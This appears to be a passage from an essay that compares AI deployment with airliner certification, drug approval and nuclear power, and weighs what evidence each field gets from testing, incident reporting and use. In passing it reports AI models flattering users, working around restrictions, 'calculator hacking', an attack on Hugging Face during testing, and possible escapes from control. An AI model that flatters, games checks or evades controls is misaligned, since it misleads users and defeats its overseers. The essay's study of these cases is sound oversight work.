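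OpenAI's failures in 2026 included both gaps that ASRS was meant to close. Managers restarted the cybersecurity tests in July without knowing what their colleagues had seen in May, and other developers waited at least ten weeks to learn about the model that had published its contest entry. A legal duty to report AI incidents would make companies disclose them but would not by itself protect an engineer who admits a mistake.

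### Why Downer thinks airliners are an exception

Regulators commonly require critical airliner systems to average at least a billion hours between failures. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, points out that a single system would have to run without failure for more than 114,000 years to demonstrate this. Engineers therefore test components and combine the results mathematically, much as in the two-engine calculation. The resulting estimate is reliable only if the tests resemble real service and the engineers understand how failures are connected. De Havilland's fatigue test and the El Al crash show how either assumption can fail.

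Yet airliners are about as reliable as the calculations predict. In his book *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that tests and models alone could never have achieved this. He attributes it to manufacturers keeping their designs stable and studying failures for decades, gradually correcting what the tests had missed. Airlines also fly large numbers of nearly identical aircraft, so the predictions can eventually be compared with their safety record. Nuclear reactors, his main contrast, are too few and too varied for that comparison.

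Downer says in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that manufacturers delayed or gave up new materials and technologies that promised large commercial advantages in order to keep designs stable. Each improvement in reliability also required engineers to understand rarer events. To go from one failure in 10,000 hours to one in 100,000, engineers must anticipate combinations of circumstances that may arise only once in 100,000 hours, and a test may not include them.

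I find this a persuasive explanation of why experience with one aircraft helps predict the next, but it is hard to test. Downer says that regulators can't define exactly what counts as a "light modification", so it is easy to decide after a crash that the change was too large. Early ETOPS also fits his explanation poorly, since the FAA accepts tests in place of much of the service experience. He could reply that those tests draw on decades of experience with similar engines.

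AI easily meets one of his requirements, because ChatGPT has so many users that a common fault in ordinary conversation will show up quickly. AI does much worse on stability, since failure rates often changed substantially even between successive models in OpenAI's replay study. ETOPS counts engine-hours for a particular combination of aeroplane and engine. A similar rule for AI would give each new model much less credit for its predecessor's record, and developers often replace a model before anyone has seen its rare failures.

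Causes are also harder to find in AI systems than in aircraft. Investigators could point to a crack at the corner of the Comet's window and explain why it had grown. OpenAI's early explanation for GPT-4o's flattery was that several training changes had combined to cause it. This is plausible, but it helps engineers much less in predicting what the next changes will do.

AI has some advantages over aircraft. Engineers can run the same model in the same situation thousands of times without wrecking anything, and they can send a fix to every user within a day. They can also replay old conversations with a new model before releasing it. These methods may make up for some of the instability, especially for common faults in chat. They are less dependable for long tasks, which are harder to replay faithfully.

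Downer's argument therefore supports wide use of a model that changes little, but gives much weaker support to iterative deployment. To get the kind of evidence aviation has, a developer would have to leave a model largely unchanged for long enough to discover its rare failures, and add new abilities slowly. It would lose customers to faster rivals, roughly the sacrifice that Downer says aircraft manufacturers once accepted.

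### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX was a new version of a familiar aircraft, but its flight-control software included a function called MCAS that could push the nose down when a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. On 29 October 2018 this happened to Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia, and the crash killed 189 people. Eight days later the FAA issued an emergency order reminding pilots how to respond. The agency had already decided that Boeing must redesign MCAS.

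According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, the FAA estimated in early December that leaving the software unchanged would lead to more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths, even with the emergency order in force. The FAA assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft and, by the committee's account, a fleet life of 30 years, which would mean about one crash every two years. Good Morning America put the fleet's life at about 45 years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying and expected Boeing to have a repair ready by July 2019.

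A rough calculation suggests why that may have seemed acceptable. The forecast of 15 crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years works out to one per 9,600 aircraft-years. At that rate, even the 387 aircraft in service by March would have had only a 2% or 3% chance of another crash between December and July. But the MAX had entered service in May 2017, and airlines had about 240 of them when the Lion Air flight crashed. The fleet had therefore flown for fewer than 350 aircraft-years with one crash, which is at least 27 times the forecast rate. One crash is too few to establish a rate, and the FAA was relying on its order to make pilots better prepared, but so large a gap was still a good reason to doubt the forecast.

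The weakest assumption was that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this with the FAA or airlines.

Boeing had also discovered in August 2017 that a warning about disagreement between the two sensors didn't work on more than 80% of the aircraft. It postponed the repair until 2020 and told neither the FAA nor the airlines. Boeing and the FAA said the warning wasn't essential for safety, but the Indonesian investigators concluded that the Lion Air crew had been less aware of what was happening without it.

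By the end of 2018, the fault in MCAS had shown up in service, the FAA knew what had to change, and Boeing was working on the repair. Meanwhile, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft with the old software, putting more people at risk. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later defended the decision to rely on pilots in the meantime, telling the House committee's staff that "pilots are part of the system". In February 2019, he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". Less than a month later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board, as JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) recounts.

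## Medicines: monitoring after approval

Regulators approve medicines knowing that some of their dangers will appear only later, when many more people take them. But before a drug can be sold in the United States, the company must normally show in controlled trials that it works, and the regulator must judge that its benefits outweigh the known risks. This process is much closer to a staged release of AI systems than to releasing them early and widely to learn from public use.

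### From 20 volunteers to millions of patients

Before a company tests a new drug on people, it must send its animal results and a trial plan to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to review them and can block the trial. The trials then grow in steps, and the FDA's *Step 3* gives their typical sizes.

| Phase | People | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that go on to the next phase |
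|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a dose the body tolerates | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Look for side effects in patients | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug helps, and collect most of the safety data | 25% to 30% |
| 4 | Several thousand | After approval | Keep checking safety | |

If those shares apply in sequence, only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 get past Phase 3. Companies drop most of the others after giving them to a few hundred people at most. AI developers also test before release, but they rarely abandon a finished model, so OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra made news.

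Even the largest of these trials is small compared with the number of people who may later take the drug. If 3,000 people join a Phase 3 trial and half of them get the drug, a side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000 has about a 14% chance of appearing even once. If a million people later take the drug, about 100 of them will have that side effect. MDedge reports that most of the trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. A harm that takes two years to develop can't appear in a six-month trial, however many patients it enrols.

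### Thalidomide

In 1957 the German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative it advertised as exceptionally safe. Doctors also recommended it for morning sickness. In late 1961 Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney independently linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and Grünenthal withdrew it in West Germany that November. By the usual estimate, it injured more than 10,000 children.

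Thalidomide had been on wide sale for four years by then, but most of that use could not have revealed the danger, because the drug causes these injuries only if a woman takes it during a few weeks of early pregnancy. The injuries also became visible only at birth, months after the mother had taken the pills, and the doctor who saw them often hadn't prescribed the drug. Once Lenz and McBride suspected thalidomide, however, they could make a strong case without a controlled trial, because such limb defects are otherwise extremely rare.

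The FDA never approved thalidomide for sale in those years. Its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, worried about reports of nerve damage in long-term users and kept asking for more evidence, including evidence about pregnancy. But the American company that wanted to sell the drug had already given it to more than 1,000 doctors to try on patients, as the law then allowed, and some American children were injured too. The release was limited in name, but so few records were kept that it protected patients poorly and taught researchers little.

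Congress changed the law in 1962 in response to a safety disaster. Until then, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA failed to object in time. The new law required the FDA's explicit approval and evidence from well-controlled studies that the drug worked. It also tightened the rules for experiments on people. Evidence of benefit matters for safety decisions because nobody can judge whether a risk is worth taking without knowing what the patient gains from it.

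### Rofecoxib

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, under the modern system in 1999. Its main attraction was that it harmed the stomach less than older painkillers. The VIGOR trial, published in 2000, compared it with one of these, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Rofecoxib was easier on the stomach, but 0.4% of the patients who took it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen.

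Merck argued that naproxen had protected its users' hearts. VIGOR had no placebo group (patients who take a dummy pill), so its results couldn't show whether naproxen had lowered the risk of heart attacks or rofecoxib had raised it. But if rofecoxib was harmless, naproxen must have prevented about three quarters of heart attacks, a much larger effect than researchers had found for aspirin. Merck's explanation was therefore not very plausible as a full account. The FDA added the heart findings to rofecoxib's label in 2002, and Merck continued to sell the drug.

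A later Merck trial, designed to test whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel, confirmed that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks, strokes and other problems caused by blood clots. Unlike the earlier trial, it compared rofecoxib with a placebo. Of 1,287 patients on rofecoxib, 46 had one of these problems, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004.

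Tens of millions of people had taken the painkiller rofecoxib before a trial with fewer than 2,600 patients settled whether it raised the risk of heart attacks. Widespread use had left the question open. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor whose patient had one had little reason to blame the drug.

David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 additional cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States. They combined the increases in risk seen in trials with the usual rate of heart disease and the number of people treated. If *E* is the number of cases expected without the drug and *R* is the factor by which the drug multiplies the risk, the excess is

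$$E \times (R-1)$$

The bowel trial estimated *R* at 1.92, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 3.11, so *R* − 1 could be anything from 0.19 to 2.11, an elevenfold range. The published estimate is less certain than it looks, but even a number several times smaller would be a terrible result for a painkiller with many alternatives.

### Separating harm from coincidence

Of the 46 patients on rofecoxib who had a heart attack or stroke in the bowel trial, roughly 24 would have had one anyway, though nobody can tell which. Comparison with the placebo group still shows roughly how many patients the drug harmed, because the trial assigned patients at random and the drug was the only systematic difference between the groups.

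Even careful monitoring can be hard to interpret without a comparison group. South Korea has required companies to follow patients who use newly approved drugs. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* examined 24 of these studies, none of which had a comparison group. In one, 40% of patients had a medical problem during treatment, and 7.5% had a serious one. The study couldn't show whether those rates were higher than normal for people with the same illness.

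Most data about chatbots has the same weakness, including OpenAI's weekly counts of users in distress and the survey that found worse outcomes among heavy users. A user's depression, like a heart attack in a 70-year-old, could have many other causes, so it is hard to attribute without a comparison group. A fault like calculator hacking is easier to trace because it is a distinctive act of the model, just as thalidomide's limb defects were easier to trace because they were otherwise rare.

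OpenAI does run controlled experiments, but its A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update measured approval and return visits instead of harm. The test also compared one chatbot with another, so it could not have detected harm to mental health that both versions caused equally. VIGOR had a milder form of this problem. To measure harm, a developer could give a new feature to a random half of a group of volunteers, make the others wait, and survey both groups for several months. Those waiting could use a rival's chatbot, but the result would still be much better evidence than usage statistics from the whole public.

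### How much approval misses

Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) reports that 32% had a significant safety event after approval, over a median follow-up of 11.7 years. Among those medicines, the median time to the first event was 4.2 years. The 123 events included 61 new boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind), 59 safety announcements and three withdrawals. Downing pointed out in Pharmacy Times' *Drug safety concerns often noted after receiving FDA approval* that many patients take these drugs before the risks become clear.

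These numbers support monitoring, but they also suggest that the trials worked well, since only three of the 222 medicines were dangerous enough to be withdrawn. Safety events were more common among medicines that the FDA had approved through a faster route or close to its deadline (Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). Having less evidence before approval may have left more safety problems to be found afterward. But faster routes also tend to be for serious diseases, and the drugs for those may be more toxic.

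The FDA often issues a milder warning about a danger before it adds a boxed warning, its strongest kind. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* found that 14 of 19 boxed warnings on antibody drugs followed an earlier FDA warning about the same danger. Most of those earlier warnings came years before the boxed warning, which gave doctors time to be careful but also meant that patients went on taking the drugs for years without the strongest warning.

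Monitoring depends heavily on reports from doctors and patients, who leave most side effects unreported. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. If 6% are reported, the earlier calculation implies that about 50 patients must suffer a side effect for the regulator to have a 95% chance of receiving even one report, and one report is rarely enough to raise an alarm. Unlike a pilot, who gains protection from punishment by admitting a mistake, a busy doctor gets nothing in return for filing a report.

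Regulators can correct a problem with a drug without banning it, by warning doctors or restricting who may take it. In *Deployment corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams proposed a similar range of measures for AI. A developer could block certain users, limit their hourly use, switch off a feature, forbid risky applications or shut the model down. They warn that customers may come to depend on a model, which makes all of these measures harder to take. OpenAI later faced this problem when it tried to retire GPT-4o.

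Their paper also illustrates how the abilities of an AI product, unlike the effects of a pill, can change with a setting. A tablet made in the fifth year after approval is chemically the same as one made in the first, so early experience still applies. In the paper's invented example, a company raises the hourly limit on requests to its model after a long period of safe use. The higher limit makes automated agents practical for the first time, and criminals use them for cyberattacks.

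Medicine offers even less evidence on whether lessons from one AI model apply to a stronger successor, because a new drug is seldom a more powerful version of the last one. Phase 1 trials are the closest parallel, since researchers raise the dose gradually and watch for harmful effects, but they study a single substance throughout.

### Medicines that the FDA approves early

Accelerated approval is medicine's nearest equivalent to releasing an AI system early. For a serious disease with few treatments, the FDA may approve a drug based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit.

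*Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* looked at 32 uses of drugs that received such approval between 2009 and 2018. The trials supporting the original approvals had a median of 164 patients. By the rule of three, if all 164 took the drug, a side effect affecting one patient in 55 could have gone undetected. The confirmatory trials had a median of 520 patients. By the time of the study, the FDA had converted 19 of the 32 approvals to regular ones, and the other 13 still rested on the early evidence or had failed.

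A later study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, covered 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020. Of these, 33 had been converted to regular approval, 11 had been withdrawn from the market and eight were still undecided. The study also found that 69% of the drugs had received a new safety warning or other action, half of them within 2.2 years. That percentage isn't comparable with Downing's 32%, because it includes routine additions to the label. Only two of the 52 drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons. Most of the other withdrawals presumably happened because the hoped-for benefit did not appear.

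Under accelerated approval, patients took some drugs for years that did little for them. Many dying patients with no other treatment would still accept that risk, and their doctors could explain it to them. The case for giving an unproven chatbot to healthy teenagers is much weaker. Accelerated approval also requires the company to answer a specific question after launch. AI developers usually promise only to learn from use in general, so nobody can tell when they have broken that promise.

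### What the law requires of AI developers

The European Union's AI Act borrows the idea of post-market monitoring from product safety. Providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, must collect data on how each system performs throughout its life. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for a death or a major disruption of infrastructure. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, including a duty to report serious incidents, have applied since August 2025.

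California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

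The definition of an incident is narrow. Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections For Employees In The AI Sector* lists four kinds:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death, injury or damage to property
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
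- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that increases catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke such behaviour

The Hugging Face attack in July was the first big test of this law, but Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The law also did not cover the break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed. The public learned that these companies' models were responsible because the companies chose to say so. Most of the deaths in the GPT-4o lawsuits would probably fall outside the law too, since a chatbot giving a suicidal person bad advice fits none of the four descriptions well.

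Drug companies must tell the FDA within 15 days about any serious and unexpected medical problem in someone who took their product, whether or not they believe the product caused it. Most of these reports are false alarms, but the FDA couldn't spot patterns early if it received only proven cases of harm.

The number of incidents companies have reported to California is not public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025), the state exempts the reports from its public records law, and its first annual summary, which will be anonymised, is due in 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the AI transparency law. Other developers are therefore learning little from the reports so far.

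New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has a similar law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends this kind of legislation as a way to produce evidence that governments can use to write better rules later. The argument is sound, but California's first year shows that such legislation works only if it requires the right evidence. OpenAI, which opposed a stricter bill in 2024, now agrees. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security.

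### Would approval work for AI?

In November 2026 a group of experts convened by Gavin Newsom, California's governor, recommended much stronger rules. The state would set basic safety standards, and independent testers would check models "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Officials could order a dangerous system shut down in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. It also says the group's report covers only catastrophic risks, not harm to children's mental health.

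The experts also suggested that the state might assign testers to companies instead of letting companies hire their own. Rif Saurous of METR, one of the organisations that test OpenAI's models, told a state hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Drug companies have a similar conflict of interest, since they run and pay for most of their own trials. To address this, the FDA sees the plan of each trial before it begins and the results afterwards, which makes it harder for a company to change what the trial was meant to test after seeing the results.

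Drug-style approval would go further than these proposals by requiring a developer to convince a regulator that a model was safe enough before releasing it. Under such a rule, OpenAI's managers could not have overruled their testers on GPT-4o by themselves. A regulator might also have required the sycophancy test that Anthropic had built three years earlier, though it could not have required tests for faults that nobody had imagined.

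The main drawback is delay, since Phase 3 alone takes one to four years and most AI models are obsolete by then. Delay also hurts people who would have benefited, an objection patients' groups have often made against the FDA. An AI regulator would probably have to accept a few weeks of evidence and attach conditions to its approval, much as the FDA does with promising cancer drugs. Those conditions would need deadlines, and the regulator would have to be willing to withdraw a popular product that missed them.

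Approval before sale would also have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing. Drug law also requires a company to show the regulator its safety plan before it first tests a drug on people, and that rule is more useful against this danger. An equivalent for AI would require a developer to show that its isolation and monitoring worked before training or testing a model that might be able to break out.

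## Nuclear power: scaling up faster than experience

American nuclear power began, like a drug trial, with a plan to grow in steps. The Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania first ran on 2 December 1957. *Shippingport Atomic Power Station* (Davis, 2017) traces it to a reactor project for aircraft carriers that the Navy had cancelled in 1953. The plant initially produced 60 megawatts (EBSCO, *First U.S. Commercial Nuclear Plant Opens*). According to a 1958 account quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace*, the reasoning was that engineers could plan stations of 200 or 300 megawatts with more confidence once they had run one of intermediate size.

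Electricity companies soon stopped waiting for that kind of experience. In 1966 the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority ordered two reactors of more than 1,000 megawatts each for Browns Ferry in Alabama. No commercial power reactor then running in the United States produced as much as 300 megawatts.

### Seventy gigawatts on order

From 1963, General Electric and Westinghouse sold 14 complete nuclear plants at fixed prices. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) explains that the companies lost a lot of money on these plants, but the low prices persuaded other buyers that nuclear power was cheap. Those buyers then ordered plants without a price guarantee. The first full-scale commercial plants of the two main designs started running in 1968 and 1969. By then, American companies had ordered another 70 gigawatts of capacity, more than 1,100 times Shippingport's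 initial output.

In their 1978 book *Light Water*, Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian write that during this boom, manufacturers, customers and government officials repeated one another's cost forecasts until people treated the forecasts as results. There was already reason to doubt them, because analysts had found by 1962 that projects attempting larger technical leaps went further over budget. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, which has data up to 1976, calls the outcome a "rags-to-riches-to-rags story".

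If companies order ten nuclear plants a year, and it takes seven years to build the first one and find its problems, they will have ordered 70 plants before they can learn from the first one. AI models take months to build instead of years, but the same arithmetic applies to any fault that takes longer to find than the next model takes to launch.

Costs usually fall as an industry gains experience. In American nuclear power they rose throughout the boom, which Gillespie and colleagues call a "reverse learning curve". Larger reactors would have produced cheaper electricity if they had taken no longer to build, but their new and more complex designs took longer, and the extra construction time cost more than the larger size saved.

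### Design faults, new rules and bad management

The rising costs are hard to attribute to a single cause. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* blames regulation and accuses progressive supporters of nuclear power of denying its effect. *Nuclear regulation*, a history published in the *Natural Resources Journal*, largely defends the regulators, concluding that before 1972 bottlenecks at suppliers were as bad as those in licensing, and that since 1974 the electricity companies themselves had caused the delays.

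Some of the expensive rules were a response to real design faults. In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant set fire to the sealing material around some cables. The fire disabled much of the emergency cooling equipment for one reactor, because the designers had run the cables of supposedly independent systems close together. The regulator later required plants to separate or protect such cables. An accountant would record this work as a cost of regulation, although it corrected a design mistake.

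Poor management is easier to identify in principle. About half of the companies that bought reactors bought only one, so they couldn't apply what they learned from building it to a second. Only one in ten managed its own construction or engineering. An error in one drawing from the reactor's manufacturer could force several other contractors to redo their work.

Growth itself may have pushed safety standards up. What is Nuclear's *Economics of nuclear power* mentions an argument for this by the energy analyst Charles Komanoff. If each of *N* reactors has a probability *p* of an accident in a year, the country should expect *N* × *p* accidents a year. A regulator that wants to keep this total constant while the fleet grows from 10 reactors to 100 must make each reactor ten times safer. The same source also lists two causes unrelated to safety, high interest rates and slowing demand for electricity.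 Gillespie and colleagues conclude that the available data can't show how much each cause contributed.

Every reactor that the study counts in the boom had been sold by 1975, so the boom ended four years before Three Mile Island, the most famous American nuclear accident.

### Three Mile Island: a known fault

Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Steam forming in the reactor pushed water up into the tank that controlled the pressure, so the gauge on that tank showed a high level while the reactor was losing water. The operators had learned never to let the tank fill, so they cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and much of the fuel overheated.

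President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. It found that the emergency pumps had started automatically and would have prevented the damage, even with the valve stuck, if the operators had left them alone.

Almost the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse in Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open, the gauge rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency cooling. The incident did no serious harm because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that at full power it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that part of the core would have been left without water.

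| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| September 1977 | The Davis-Besse incident | The manufacturer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do |
| January 1978 | An NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake | The NRC did not notify the plants |
| February 1978 | A senior engineer at the manufacturer asked for clearer instructions for operators | The request got lost inside the company |
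| April 1978 | A TVA engineer sent the manufacturer his own analysis of the misleading gauge | The company took nine months to reply and did not warn its customers |

The commission thought that acting on the senior engineer's warning could have prevented the accident. Such warnings look clearer in hindsight than they did among all the other reports that the NRC and the manufacturer received, but several people had already recognized this one as important, which is normally the hard part. The manufacturer and the NRC needed only to write to the plants.

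Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, once at the same Three Mile Island reactor. After that failure, the plant's owner hastily installed a control room light that showed only whether the valve had been sent a signal to close, not whether it had closed. When the valve stuck open again on 28 March, the operators believed it was shut, partly because of the light.

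Even a letter might not have been enough, because at Three Mile Island analysts with no nuclear background sorted the reports from other plants, and the reports could take months to reach the right person. The training department held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience. The plant's trainee operators had scored above the national average in the NRC's exams, but those exams tested little of what they needed on the morning of the accident.

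The lesson of Davis-Besse applied almost perfectly to Three Mile Island because the two plants had the same manufacturer and the same fault. Even the easiest kind of learning from use can fail if nobody is responsible for passing the lesson on.

### Chernobyl: the effect measured at Ignalina

Soviet engineers did pass on a warning about their reactors, but it made no difference either. The RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl, used boron rods to absorb neutrons and slow the chain reaction. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the boron, and graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water does. When an operator fully withdrew a rod, some water remained beneath the graphite at the bottom of the core. Lowering the rod replaced this water with graphite, so for the first few seconds, inserting the rods to stop the reactor could increase the power near the bottom.

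Engineers measured this effect in 1983 while starting up the first reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. According to INSAG-7, a 1992 report by an international group of safety experts, the designers told the other RBMK plants about the effect and said they would change the design, but did not. They also recommended temporary precautions, but the plants' operating instructions never included them. People apparently believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would not arise.

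Those conditions arose at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, during a test at low power. The operators had withdrawn nearly all the rods. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded. The rods were only part of the cause. An RBMK also gained power as its cooling water boiled, and the operators had broken some of their own rules. The experts' first report, in 1986, put most of the blame on the operators, but INSAG-7 gave much more weight to the design.

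At Ignalina the effect was small enough to tolerate because the engineers were running a controlled test with the reactor in a safe state. The size of the effect depended on how many rods were out and where in the core the power was concentrated. The engineers measured it correctly but misjudged how far operators might take the reactor from the test conditions. A harmless result in ordinary conditions can mislead AI developers too. OpenAI's earlier models gave up when they met restrictions that its long-running model later worked around.

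### Making plants learn from one another

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. INPO sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect and grade each member, and the chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting. It also circulates lessons from failures and checks whether plants have acted on them, a check that was missing before Three Mile Island. Its members have a strong reason to cooperate, because an accident at the worst plant harms the whole industry. But INPO keeps its inspection reports confidential, so the public can't tell how strict it is.

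Plants also have to send the NRC a licensee event report about each significant failure. They had to do this before the Three Mile Island accident too, but collecting reports is only useful if someone studies them. The NRC's advisory committee published a review of the reports from 1976 to 1978 in September 1979, six months after the accident (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1980).

The NRC then began to estimate how close each reported failure had come to damaging a reactor core. Suppose that a pump fails and two safeguards remain, one that fails once in 20 demands and another that fails once in 50. If the safeguards are independent, the chance that the failure would have led to core damage was

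$$\frac{1}{20}\times\frac{1}{50}=\frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

The NRC calls an event a precursor if this chance was at least one in a million. It later estimated the chance at Davis-Besse in 1977 at about 7%.

Adding up these probabilities gives an estimate of how often accidents should happen, even if none has. If 1,000 reactor-years passed without an accident but with 20 precursors like the pump failure, the expected number of accidents would be 20 × 1/1,000 = 0.02, or about one for every 50,000 reactor-years. The accident-free record alone could only rule out rates above about one in 333 reactor-years. As with the two-engine calculation, the estimate can be too low if one cause could defeat all the remaining safeguards. The method would have underestimated the danger at Browns Ferry if the analysts had not known where the cables ran.

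AI companies could keep similar records. When an agent gets past one control and another stops it, the developer can test how often the second control would fail in the same situation. The developer can then estimate a failure rate even from an incident without consequences, although that rate may change with every new model.

American plants run much better than they did in 1980. That year, they produced about 56% of the electricity they could have produced at full power all year. The figure rose to 88% in 2000 and has usually been above 90% since. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year to less than one. INPO probably contributed to these improvements, but specialist companies also bought many of the plants, and some poor performers closed.

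High output can also hide neglect. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant involved in the 1977 warning, found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only an inner lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the pressure. The NRC had wanted plants at risk of such leaks to inspect their lids by the end of 2001, but had let Davis-Besse keep running until February. The agency later estimated the chance of core damage in the year before the discovery at about 6 in 1,000.

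### Why operation can't prove that accidents are very rare

A common target for existing reactors is no more than one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. The world has about 440 power reactors. If all of them just met the target, the average time between accidents would be

$$\frac{1}{440\times 0.0001}\approx 23\text{ years}$$

The last column of the table, calculated with the rule of three, shows how long all 440 reactors would have to run without an accident to demonstrate each rate.

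| Accidents per reactor-year | Average time between accidents | Time without an accident needed to show that the rate is lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.3 years | 7 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23 years | 68 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 227 years | 682 years |

Before Three Mile Island, the United States had more than 400 reactor-years of experience, which ruled out only accident rates above about one per 133 reactor-years. With some 70 reactors running, the record was still consistent with an accident every two years. A 1974 government study gave a better warning than this record did. It found small leaks much more likely than the large pipe breaks the NRC concentrated on, and the Kemeny Commission thought the study's figures should have led people to expect an accident like this one.

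Power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, with core-damage accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Three accidents in that time would mean one per 6,700 reactor-years, with a 95% range from about one in 2,300 to one in 32,000. The true range is wider. At Fukushima a single tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors, so the total depends on whether one counts sites or reactors, and the count also omits some older partial meltdowns. The record of the RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl, is also little guide to the safety of a modern American reactor, which is why Downer thinks statistics can't justify trust in reactors as they do in airliners.

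For AI, the result depends heavily on what one counts as a trial. Chatbot replies are plentiful, but if the worry is that a large training run ends in an escape, each run is one trial. A company that made ten such runs a year would need 300 years without an escape to show that escapes happen in fewer than one run in 1,000.

### One accident and everyone's consent

The accident at Three Mile Island released little radiation. The commission estimated that the roughly two million people within 50 miles received less than 1% of their usual yearly dose from natural sources. The confusion was more alarming. NRC officials recommended an evacuation based on partly wrong information, and for days some of them wrongly feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. The governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave.

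The American boom was already over when the accident happened, because orders had dried up, but the accident made a revival much harder. The commission warned that without fundamental changes the industry would destroy public confidence in itself. Later accidents had clearer political effects, even in countries with quite different reactors. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and Italy closed its plants. Germany shut eight reactors soon after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and its last three in 2023, although none of them was at risk of a comparable tsunami.

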